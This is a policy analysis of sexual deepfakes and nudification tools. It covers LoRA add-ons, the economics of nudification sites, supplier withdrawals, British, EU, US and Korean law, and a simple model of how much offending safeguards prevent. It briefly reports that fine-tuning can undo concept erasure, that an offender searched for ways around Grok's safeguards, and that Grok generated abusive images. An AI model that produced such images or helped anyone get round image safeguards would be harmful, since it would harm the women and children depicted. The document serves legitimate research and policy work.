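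All three attacks in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* leave the model's weights unchanged. Someone with a downloaded copy can also train it further, which can restore an ability the developer removed. These evaluations give no reason to expect concept removal to survive further training. Concept removal might still discourage a teenager who downloads a model and tries it once, but it is unlikely to stop someone who runs a paid bot. It is more useful to a hosted provider, whose customers can't alter the weights.

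Developers can remove famous faces in the same way. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing 100 celebrities from a model in 4.3 seconds on a single data-centre chip, with little effect on pictures of other celebrities. A developer could use this method on K-pop singers before releasing a model. That would help prevent fakes generated from a written description alone, which Article 14-2 may not cover. It can't protect a student, since users can teach the model any face.

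### Add-ons that reproduce one person

Users usually add a new face to a model with a small file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The original weights stay fixed, and training produces a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts them. In a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, adjusting each weight separately would take a million numbers. A typical LoRA instead computes the adjustments by multiplying two narrow grids, say 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together contain 16,000 numbers. Artists use these files to reproduce a drawing style or keep a character's appearance consistent, but the same technique can reproduce a real person's likeness.

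In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted such models that were publicly available. They first collected data on every model that users of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80 percent were LoRA add-ons.

They then looked more closely at 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds. They labelled each one by hand, based on its name and description. Almost 2,100 were meant to reproduce an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those people were women.

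The tags don't reliably show how many of the 34,439 models were meant for making sexual deepfakes. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of them "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. Nobody can count the images people made at home, and download counts don't settle the question because one download could have produced thousands of images or none.

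Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous. Users had tagged 1,165 of the models "Instagram", and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs, fewer than many students have posted. An add-on helps an offender make many new pictures of the same woman, though he doesn't need one to undress her in a single photograph. It is unclear whether Article 14-2 covers the new pictures.

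These models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, so few of the 2,804 uploaders can have uploaded them for the money. About half of the uploaders had shared only one model, while one had shared 975.

Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025, but users had kept copies. They uploaded more than 5,000 of these to Hugging Face, according to a 404 Media report cited by Ding and colleagues, even though Hugging Face's rules already forbade publishing content without the consent of the people in it. Those 5,000 are about 15 percent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban may have made most of the models harder to find, though nobody knows how many still circulate privately.

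People who can't make an add-on can pay someone else to make one. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 offers of sexual AI services on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers. Some sellers offered to train custom sexually explicit models. Nearly 88 percent of the offers broke Fiverr's rules on pornography and deepfakes.

### The undressing business

Earlier deepfake communities relied on face-swap software that took considerable skill to use, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). A nudification site's user needs only a photograph and sometimes a way to pay.

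In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024. They recorded what each site advertised but uploaded no photographs, to avoid giving anyone's picture to the operators. Nineteen sites specialised in undressing women, and half also offered to put the person into a sexual scene. Ten said in their terms of service that users needed the person's consent, but none tried to verify it.

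On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 cents on average, and prices ranged from 6 cents to a dollar. The Telegram bot that Hankyoreh tested in the same summer charged 49 cents. Eight of the sites gave away undressed pictures but blurred or watermarked them until the customer paid.

Five sites also sold access to their software so that others could offer it under their own names. Many site operators said they had built on open-source models. An open-weight model can therefore pass through two businesses before it reaches the user, who may not know which model made the picture. That would help explain why Korean case reports rarely mention the model.

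The sites also pay people to bring in customers. Eight of the 20 had affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their terms paid between 25 and 50 percent of what new customers spent. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, describes a site that claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40 percent. If that is true, its affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

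Estimates of the total audience differ widely. The institute found 181 sites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The ten largest had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, an article in Indicator, which investigates online deception, reports just over 10 million visits to ten of the top nudification sites in October 2025.

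Demand is unlikely to have grown fivefold in so short a time. The institute also counted face-swap sites, video generators and clothes changers that people could misuse, and many of their visitors must have come for other reasons. Adding up each site's unique visitors also counts people who used several sites more than once. The lower figure is probably closer to the number of visits to sites built mainly for undressing people, though it leaves out smaller sites and Telegram bots.

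Revenue is even harder to establish. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites and made what they believe is the first estimate of the industry's revenue. Ding and colleagues give the figure as over $36 million.

### The companies these sites depend on

Most nudification sites rely on the same few companies as ordinary online shops. The table gives the institute's figures for its 181 sites, except the sign-in figure, which comes from Lakatos and Mantzarlis.

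| Service | Who provides it | What operators can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Cloudflare for 104 sites, Vercel for 28 | Move to another company |
| Web address | Namecheap for 65 sites | Register a new address or use a spare one |
| Sign-in | Google for 53 of 85 sites | Let customers register by email |
| Payment | Card and payment brands, crypto services, Telegram Stars | Switch to another method |
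| Search | Search engines, for 25% of visits to the ten largest sites | Pay affiliates to post links |
| Advertising and social media | Display ads for 2.7% of those visits, social media for 3.6% | Rely on search and returning customers |

All of these companies can withdraw their services, often by enforcing their existing rules, but they first have to know which sites to cut off. Cole's *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, Google and Proton were also among the main suppliers to sites that host deepfakes. The study it describes covered 88 sites, and K-pop idols were among the women shown on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). Google replied that it could not investigate without the specific addresses. Researchers often leave the names of such sites out of their publications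 to avoid sending visitors to them, but they could still give the names to the companies privately.

There may be fewer operators than sites. When the institute examined 28 sites closely, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses that shared an icon, a sign of common ownership. Some operators seem to keep several addresses so that losing one does not close the business. One of the busiest sites was registered in England and Belize and had terms of service governed by Estonian law.

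Payments to these sites are harder to cut off than the logos on the sites suggest. Some sites show a card form but pass the money through a cryptocurrency service, so the card company may not know what the customer is buying. One site recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues examined, 17 accepted cryptocurrency and five accepted nothing else.

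Operators still go to some trouble to offer card payments, presumably because many customers want them. A 15-year-old may find it much harder to buy cryptocurrency than to use a parent's card. A site that could no longer accept cards might therefore lose many of its youngest customers, even if it stayed in business.

Advertising for nudification tools gets more attention than its share of visits would justify. Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools in 2025 despite promising a crackdown that June, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Removing all the advertisements would hardly affect the ten largest sites, which get over half their visits from people who go directly to the site. But an advertisement on Instagram can reach a pupil who was not looking for such a tool, so a visit that starts this way may matter more than the average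 one.

### What happened when suppliers withdrew

App stores are one of the clearer examples of companies acting against these tools. Ding and colleagues write that in early 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women or put them in minimal clothing. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found such apps easily in March, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Nobody has reported whether their users stopped or switched to websites.

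The best-studied case of a provider withdrawing its service is that of MrDeepfakes, a site where people had posted deepfakes and bought custom ones since 2018. It shut down in early May 2025, with a notice saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service, CBS News reported. The site had survived years of criticism, but it closed after losing this one unnamed provider and did not return under the same name.

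Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the closure's effect on the anonymous message board 4chan and two large pornography sites. They used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without it. The actual numbers stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and requests for new fakes rose. The researchers concluded that the activity had moved elsewhere.

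That is good evidence that closing the hub did not scare off people on the other sites, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase there. Image generators were improving throughout the period, which would have raised the number of deepfakes but not of other pornography, so the estimate may have been too low. On one site, the increase began before the closure. The House of Representatives had also passed the Take It Down Act a week before the closure, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. The study also does not compare the increase with the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed, so total activity could have fallen.

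Indicator also found that visits to its ten nudification sites rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its earlier average. By then MrDeepfakes had closed and Meta had announced its crackdown, but most of the suppliers in the table were still serving these sites.

The record therefore shows that uncoordinated pressure has not shrunk the business, but a joint withdrawal by the main suppliers remains untested. Gibson and colleagues cite a precedent in email spam, where researchers traced a network's profits to three banks and the network stopped once that payment route was closed. Operators who accept cryptocurrency would be harder to stop this way. Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes profit as central to the industry, so even just making sites less profitable could drive some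 of them out. Prosecutors can also sue the operators directly, as Mantzarlis describes in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026).

### Whether developers should release the weights

Supporters of open weights can point out that most people use them for something harmless. About 90 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions that Hawkins and colleagues labelled showed no sign of being meant for deepfakes or sexual images, though the figure for Flux was only about 69 percent. Artists can adapt these models to their own style, small companies can compete without renting a model from a larger company, and people can edit private photographs without sending them to a server.

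Research may be the strongest argument for releasing model weights. Scientists could develop concept removal and test it with attacks because they had the weights. If only the developers could examine a model, outsiders would have to rely on their assurances about how well its safeguards worked, and xAI's dealings with the Canadian privacy commissioner show how unreliable such assurances can be. Grok also shows that keeping a model on a company's servers doesn't prevent abuse if the company fails to use the control it has.

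The best argument against releasing open weights is that a release can't be undone. When Grok's safeguards failed, xAI could change them for everyone. If Stability AI discovers that an old model can be used to undress children in photos, it can publish a better one and ask websites to delete the first, but it can't reach the copies on people's computers. This harms the women in the pictures, whom nobody consulted before the release. The developer also can't identify who made an image, which a hosted provider sometimes can.

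Better models evidently attract new misuse even when older ones remain available. In the Oxford data, uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, although Stable Diffusion had been available for two years. The Telegram bot that 404 Media described ran on an open video model that was only a month old. Both cases are evidence against an argument supporters of open release often make, that holding back the next model would achieve little because capable ones are already public. The argument is more convincing for simply undressing people in still photographs, which older models already do well enough to humiliate someone.

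Gibson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers of high-risk models would require users to apply for access, as American health researchers do to get genetic data. Scientists could still use the models, but a single leaked copy would defeat the restriction. It would also exclude many of the hobbyists and small companies that open release is meant to help.

The case for restriction is strongest for new models that are especially good at editing photographs of people or turning them into video, and for add-ons that reproduce a real person without consent. Few artists or researchers need an add-on that reproduces a stranger from Instagram, and removing it from a public site leaves other open models and add-ons available. The weights of older general-purpose models are already public, so any restriction has to fall on the businesses that sell access to these models and the companies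 that keep those businesses online.

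## Laws that restrict the tools

In 2026 Britain made it a crime to supply a nudification tool, and the European Union banned AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes. South Korea's first general law on AI took effect the same year, but it covers labeling and risk management, with no such ban. The main federal law in the United States applies only once someone has published an image or threatened to.

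| Law | Who has to obey it | What breaks it | Whether safeguards are a defence | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or offer AI | Missing notices or labels; for the largest models, no risk management | The Act has no ban on sexual deepfakes | Fine of 30 million won | 22 January 2026 |
| Britain, nudification tools | Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies one | A reasonable person would think the tool was for making intimate fakes | Yes, if the accused proves "all reasonable steps" | 3 years in prison | 29 June 2026 |
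| Britain, child abuse image generators | The same people, and anyone who possesses one | The tool was made or adapted for such images | No | 5 years in prison | Not yet in force in August 2026 |
| EU, AI Act | Providers and professional users | Abusive purpose, or foreseeable abuse without adequate safeguards | Yes, for tools with another purpose | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 December 2026 |
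| US, Take It Down Act | People who publish images; platforms | Publishing without consent; failing to remove within 48 hours | The Act does not regulate generators | 2 years in prison for images of adults; civil penalties for platforms | May 2025; May 2026 for platforms |

A law that restricts tools has to distinguish a bot sold for undressing women from an ordinary image editor that some customers misuse. A test based on what a tool can do would cover nearly every modern image generator, while a test based on the supplier's intent would let a careless company argue that it never intended any abuse.

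### Labels and risk duties in Korea

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three months after the ban on possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes. The Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI, and to label what it produces. Labels on pictures or videos that are hard to tell from real ones must be clear enough for users to notice.

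The Act's more demanding duties require developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, but they apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took well under a thousandth of that amount, so a model far too small for these duties can still digitally undress someone in a photograph. A separate category of "high-impact" AI covers areas such as healthcare, hiring and loans, and does not list image generators.

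A company that leaves out a label can be fined up to 30 million won, but only after it ignores an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is the same for a person who views one sexual deepfake. The science ministry promised not to impose fines on companies for at least the first year, so there has been little time for an enforcement record to develop under the Act.

Korean civic groups had wanted a list of prohibited AI uses like the one in the EU's AI Act, but the Assembly left it out. The 2024 reforms didn't make it an offence to supply a nudification tool either. In their study for Gyeonggi province, 백 and 박 describe the EU Act as regulation at the "supply stage", but the gaps they stress in Korean law concern images, such as the lack of an offence for keeping a sex video after a former partner withdraws consent.

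Prosecutors could still charge the operator of a Telegram bot under Article 14-2, arguing that the operator made the fake because the operator's software edited the victim's photograph. They could also charge the operator as an accessory to the customer's offence, which requires proof that the operator knew about the crime and meant to help. Knowledge and intent are fairly easy to prove when the bot invites people to upload a picture of a woman they like. Neither charge works well against a developer who publishes a general open-weight model and has no contact with its users.

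### Britain's reasonable-person test

The British offence comes from section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Two ministers explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the government had promised a ban in its strategy on violence against women and girls and was also responding to an amendment by Baroness Bertin.

The offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a program, file or service for generating "purported intimate images" of a person. Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the tool was for that use, but they don't have to prove what the supplier privately intended. A site's name, advertisements and sample pictures would all be relevant, so calling an undressing site a "fashion editor" would do little to protect its operator.

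That definition does not mention consent. Instead, the accused has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making intimate images without the consent of the person shown. A service for adults who want fake nudes of themselves could therefore stay legal if it checked that the customer was the person in the photograph. A court would be unlikely to accept a consent clause in a site's terms of service as "all reasonable steps" if the site did not check that users complied with it.

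Websites that host other people's files are exempt as long as they don't know that a file is such a generator and promptly remove it when they find out. This applies to sites like Civitai and Hugging Face, where users share add-ons for image models. A victim or a charity could notify the site, which would then risk prosecution if it left the file up. The rule is less useful against an add-on that only reproduces a woman's face, because the uploader can avoid any mention of sex and leave it to others to make sexual images with it.

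The legal position of a general-purpose chatbot with weak filters is much less certain, because a jury might well decide that its provider supplied it for answering questions and editing pictures in general. Parliament dealt with such services separately. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, to AI services. They can impose duties on providers, including those abroad, over illegal AI-generated content. Ministers must publish draft rules or report on their progress by 31 December 2026. Until ministers use this power, British law remains weaker against careless general-purpose tools than against purpose-built ones.

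The rules on child abuse images are stricter. Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, supply or possess a tool made or adapted to create such images. There is no "reasonable steps" defence, but a person has a defence if they prove that they had no reason to suspect what the tool was, or that they received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A government factsheet on the Act describes the target as models "optimised" for this purpose, which often reproduce the likeness of real children. An ordinary image generator would fall outside the offence even if someone could misuse it, because it wasn't made or adapted for abuse.

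Of these laws, only the ban on possession could apply to an open-weight model on a private computer. Once the section is in force, anyone who downloads an add-on trained to make child abuse images will commit an offence, even if they never generate an image. Possessing software designed to digitally undress adults is legal, but using it on someone without their consent is not. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force, on 6 February, the offences of creating such an image of an adult without consent and asking someone else to create one.

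### The EU's test of foreseeable abuse

EU governments and the European Parliament added the European ban in 2026. It was not in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Governments and Parliament agreed on the package on 7 May after nine hours of talks, in the wake of the Grok scandal, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

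Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The abstentions are poor evidence of doubts about the ban, because the same vote also postponed many of the AI Act's other rules.

The new provision makes it unnecessary to rely on the original AI Act's ban on manipulative and deceptive AI, which 백 and 박 had thought might already prohibit tools for sexual deepfakes. That ban concerns systems that distort people's behaviour, whereas a nudification tool does what its user asks and harms somebody else.

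The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put a system on the European market in either of two situations:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose
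- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards

This second test was written for providers like xAI. A company that sells a general assistant can't avoid it by citing an innocent purpose or a usage policy. But a single prohibited image doesn't make the system illegal, because the result must be foreseeable and reproducible, and the safeguards must be inadequate.

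The regulation's introduction mentions filtering training data, training models to refuse, checking requests and results, and giving people a way to report abuse. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A regulator could therefore give Grok and its competitors the same prompts, as Reuters did in January 2026. If three companies' tools refused and one complied, the company behind that tool would struggle to argue that better safeguards were impossible.

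But Grok's most common output in that episode would mostly stay legal under the new rule. The regulation excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show explicit activity, so it doesn't cover a picture of a classmate in an ordinary bikini. Korean law is broader, since a court there has convicted a man under Article 14-2 for fakes of a clothed colleague. The EU chose the narrower definition partly to protect uses such as virtual fitting rooms.

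Open-weight developers get no general exemption from the AI Act's bans, but the new rule takes their situation into account. If a developer publishes an image generator with a separate filter that a user can delete with one line of code, the deletion doesn't seem to be a "significant technical modification", so the developer may need safeguards that are harder to remove. The developer has a better defence if the user has to train the model on thousands of nude pictures. Someone who does that training and sells the result as an undressing app becomes a provider with a prohibited purpose. When people get round the safeguards, the corrective measures a provider must take depend partly on how it released the system, because it can't update copies it doesn't control.

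The rule on users applies only to "deployers" who use a system to make the prohibited material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. If a 15-year-old uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, the AI Act therefore applies to the company behind the app, but the boy's own conduct is left to national criminal law.

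The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the tool from the market would be more serious.

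The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms and systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can demand documents, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. National authorities supervise most other tools, including undressing sites that run someone else's open model.

### American removal duties and lawsuits

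The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including sexual deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules.

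Neither part limits what an image generator may produce. A man who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it on his computer does not break the Act. If a chatbot posts a fake publicly, the victim can have that picture removed, but the Act does not stop the chatbot from making another. The removal duty still helps Koreans whose images end up on American platforms, but only after the victim or someone acting for her has found the image.

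Some states go further, mainly by punishing users. 백 and 박 write that in 2023 Texas made it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake of an adult, punishable by up to a year in jail. More than 20 states treat possession of deepfake abuse material showing children as a serious crime, and a few also punish viewing it.

Since January 2026, California's AB 621 has allowed victims and public prosecutors to sue people who knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. A supplier that keeps serving such a service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it is presumed to know what it is supporting. This puts pressure on the payment, hosting and sign-in companies that nudification sites rely on. It also addresses Google's objection that it can't investigate without specific addresses, because the evidence a supplier receives identifies the service.

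San Francisco started earlier, using laws not written for AI. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 large nudification sites under California's law on unfair business practices. The sites had received about 200 million visits in six months. Mantzarlis reported that by 2026 the city had sued the operators of at least 22 nudifiers. With such a suit, the city doesn't have to catch each customer. It argues that the business itself is unlawful because it depends on helping customers break other laws.

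In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI undressing apps, under contract law to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused the company of repeatedly evading its advertising review. Even if Meta wins completely, the suit will only keep the apps off Meta's services, because Meta isn't challenging the company's right to sell them elsewhere.

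### What enforcement has achieved

On 5 December 2026, the European ban was three days old and had no enforcement record. The British offence was five months old, too new to have produced a meaningful number of trials, and the American removal duty had applied for under seven months. It is too early to tell from these laws whether restricting tools reduces the number of sexual deepfakes.

Older laws have produced some results against individual sites. By June 2025 ten of the sites in San Francisco's first suit had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. One defendant, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites.

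Regulators elsewhere got similar results. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Clothoff to stop processing Italian users' data. In November Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its nudification site lacked adequate age checks. By then the site had already blocked British visitors. The same month, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that a British company had withdrawn its nudification services from Australia after a formal warning. Australians had been visiting them about 100,000 times a month.

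In several of these cases, a site left one market and stayed open in others. This gives schoolgirls in Melbourne some protection, because a teenager who finds the site blocked may not look for another. But the operator stays in business, and a determined user can use a VPN to appear to be in another country. Some people whose usual site closed or blocked them may have moved to another, which would help explain why traffic to the leading sites held up in 2025.

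It is also hard to tell a closed business from one that has moved to a spare web address or a new Telegram bot, so the number of sites taken offline is a poor measure of success. Regulators would learn more by tracking visits and revenue across the whole industry before and after they act.

### Speech, vague standards and foreign operators

Some critics object to how the EU adopted its ban. The digital rights group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), accepts that the harms are real but calls the new prohibitions rushed. The AI Act already had a regular procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices, but lawmakers used a simplification package instead. This is a fair complaint about process but a weaker argument against the ban itself, since a slower procedure could have led to much the same text.

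The haste does create a practical problem, because the ban began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026) while the Commission's guidelines for it are still a draft. The public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A small company with a legitimate image editor must guess what "reasonable and adequate" means, and may block harmless pictures to be safe. Operators of undressing sites can't claim the same uncertainty, because the sites' purpose makes them illegal whatever safeguards the guidelines recommend. Regulators could reasonably start with those sites and give general-purpose providers time to adjust.

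A restriction on tools can also stop people from making lawful pictures. The EU's regulation does not cover cartoons, nudes that show nobody identifiable, or medical images, and its introduction justifies the ban as closely tailored to protect victims' dignity and privacy. Satire is harder to accommodate because the ban covers a realistic nude of a politician even if the scene around it is absurd. An artist would have to draw a caricature or get the politician's consent. This limits expression, but only modestly, since satirists have many other ways to mock a politician.

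Researchers have a stronger complaint about the British offence, because its specific defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence services and Ofcom, but not universities. A scientist who adapts a model to test how easily it produces fake nudes would have to rely on the "all reasonable steps" defence and prove it in court. Keeping the model on a secure computer should be enough, though some universities may avoid the risk. The EU expressly allows tests of whether systems comply with its ban on child abuse material, as long as national law provides a defence for them.

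The American removal duty raises a different worry about speech. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms with 48 hours to act would delete lawful images without checking, and that people could send false complaints to silence critics. Anyone who complains must sign a statement of good faith, but the Act sets no specific penalty for a false one. Requiring safeguards in a generator avoids that problem because nobody has published anything yet. But a user whose harmless request the generator refuses may never learn why and usually has nobody to appeal to.

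Jurisdiction is the most serious practical difficulty. The British offence reaches British citizens and companies abroad, which matters because some nudification businesses are registered in England. An anonymous operator in a country that won't cooperate can ignore the British police and the AI Office. Lawmakers can put duties on the companies that supply such operators, as California has done, though some operators will find other suppliers.

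Large general-purpose providers are easier to regulate because they have offices, customers and bank accounts in the countries that regulate them. They may still change the tool only in countries that require it, as X said it would with some of its restrictions on Grok. Korea's ban on making sexual deepfakes gives providers a reason to block such requests from Korean users. But unless a provider faces a penalty for failing to block them, it can largely decide how effective the block is.

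## Which Korean cases generator restrictions could have prevented

Restrictions on image generators, such as chatbot filters or bans on undressing apps, could not have prevented fakes that people pasted together in a photo editor. How much they could have prevented in Korea depends on who the offenders were, which tools they used, and what they would have done if those tools had blocked their requests. Police and court reports describe the offenders fairly well but rarely name the tools.

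### Four offenders and what could stop them

Most people in the Korean cases fit at least one row of this table, and some fit several.

| Offender | Restrictions that reach the act | Punishment that reaches the act |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil who uses a free app on impulse | Refusal by the provider; removal from app stores; a ban on supplying nudification tools | The offence of making a fake, from age 14; juvenile measures from age 10; school discipline |
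| Member who sends a photograph to a Telegram bot | Removal of the bot; loss of its payment route; a ban on supplying such tools | The offences of making and possessing a fake |
| Seller who runs an open-weight model | Limits on new models and on add-ons that copy a real person | The offences of making and distributing |
| Viewer who makes nothing | None directly | The possession and viewing offence |

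Restrictions are most likely to stop pupils who act on impulse. A small number of American teenagers have told researchers that they made fake nudes of their peers, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). They found the tools in app stores, on social media or through ordinary web searches, where companies can remove them before pupils see them. Their motives included arousal, curiosity, peer pressure and revenge. Curious pupils may lose interest after one refusal, but those who want revenge have a reason to keep looking.

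A filter works as well on a child's request as on an adult's, while punishment is least useful against the youngest offenders. About one in six of the suspects police booked in 2024 were under 14, too young for a criminal court.

Generator restrictions could plausibly have stopped the eight boys at the Gyeonggi middle school, though nobody has published which tool they used. Restrictions seem less likely to have stopped the Incheon teenager who made fakes of his teachers, because he did so on 35 occasions. If he used a hosted generator, though, its provider could have noticed on any of those occasions and closed his account.

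Even if OpenAI blocked every sexual request it receives, someone could still send a photograph to a Telegram bot that doesn't follow mainstream rules. Only a restriction on the bot itself, or on the companies it depends on, would make a difference. Korea tried something similar with websites in August 2026, when the media standards commission ordered blocks on 64 sites that generate pornography or deepfakes with AI, according to Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026). These blocks don't affect bots inside Telegram, and anyone with a VPN can still open the sites.

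The bot that Hankyoreh tested gave new users two free images and rewarded them for inviting friends. Without the free images, a curious member would have had to buy cryptocurrency before he got his first fake. Some evidence suggests that the rewards matter too. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined posts on Reddit and the message board 4chan from June to November 2025. Mentions of the nudification app that Reddit users promoted most fell sharply after October, when its operator reserved the right to cancel rewards and take back credits. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. But the study measured promotion rather than use, and some customers moved to other apps.

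Stopping someone from buying a sexual deepfake might also keep him from later making them. Cha and colleagues describe a case, reported in 2021, in which a middle school student paid someone online for a sexual deepfake of two 15-year-old girls. The student then learned the technique, made 177 fakes and sold them through Telegram rooms. If his first order had failed, he might have given up or learned the technique sooner.

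Restrictions do little to stop a seller who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that people on 4chan shared nearly all their sexual add-on models through a single archive site. Other sites had deleted 63 percent of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them. Hardware is a modest obstacle, since an image model needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a video model about 24, which many home computers lack.

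Sellers are easier to punish than other makers because they have to advertise and take payment, which undercover officers can find. Each arrest can also matter more because one person can produce hundreds of items. The most prolific maker on the 4chan board posted 780 items in 41 days, and the 15-year-old in Moon's report had made 590 videos.

Safeguards in a generator can prevent people from viewing a fake only by stopping it from being made, because they have no effect on pictures that already exist. At least 42 people were in the room where the doctoral student's fakes circulated. However, the fakes with the largest audiences probably come from prolific makers, whom restrictions are least likely to stop. Viewing therefore has to be addressed mostly through the possession and viewing offence, though police seldom find people who only look.

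It is harder to tell whether generator restrictions would have stopped the graduate student with 1,141 fakes. The court found no evidence that he had distributed any, so the provider of his tool may have been the only one able to notice him early. But he had looked up ways around Grok's safeguards, which suggests that he would have tried another tool after a refusal.

Even a good filter would probably have missed some recent cases. The colleague shown in the Seoul official's AI-generated couple pictures was clothed, so a provider that checked only for nudity would have allowed the images.

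### A simple model

The share of offences that safeguards prevent can be written as

prevented = p × b × r

Suppose 60 percent of offences involve tools that safeguards cover, the safeguards block 90 percent of attempts on those tools, and half of the blocked users give up instead of switching to another tool. Safeguards then prevent 27 percent of offences (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27). If punishment separately deters 30 percent of the rest, about 51 percent of offences remain (0.73 × 0.70 ≈ 0.51).

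All the values in this model are illustrative. The table changes one at a time.

| Illustrative case | p | b | r | Prevented by safeguards | Remaining if punishment deters 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% | 51% |
| Few offences within reach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% | 64% |
| Most offences within reach | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 41% | 42% |
| Weak filter | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% | 60% |
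| Nearly perfect filter | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 30% | 49% |
| Most blocked users switch | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5% | 66% |
| Most blocked users give up | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49% | 36% |

Improving an already good filter adds little, since raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 prevents only another 3 percent of offences. Whether blocked users switch matters much more. With p and b at their starting values, safeguards would prevent more than the 30 percent of offences that punishment deters only if r exceeded about 0.56.

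Deterrence matters just as much. With the other inputs at their starting values, about 66 percent of offences remain if punishment deters only 10 percent, and about 37 percent remain if it deters half.

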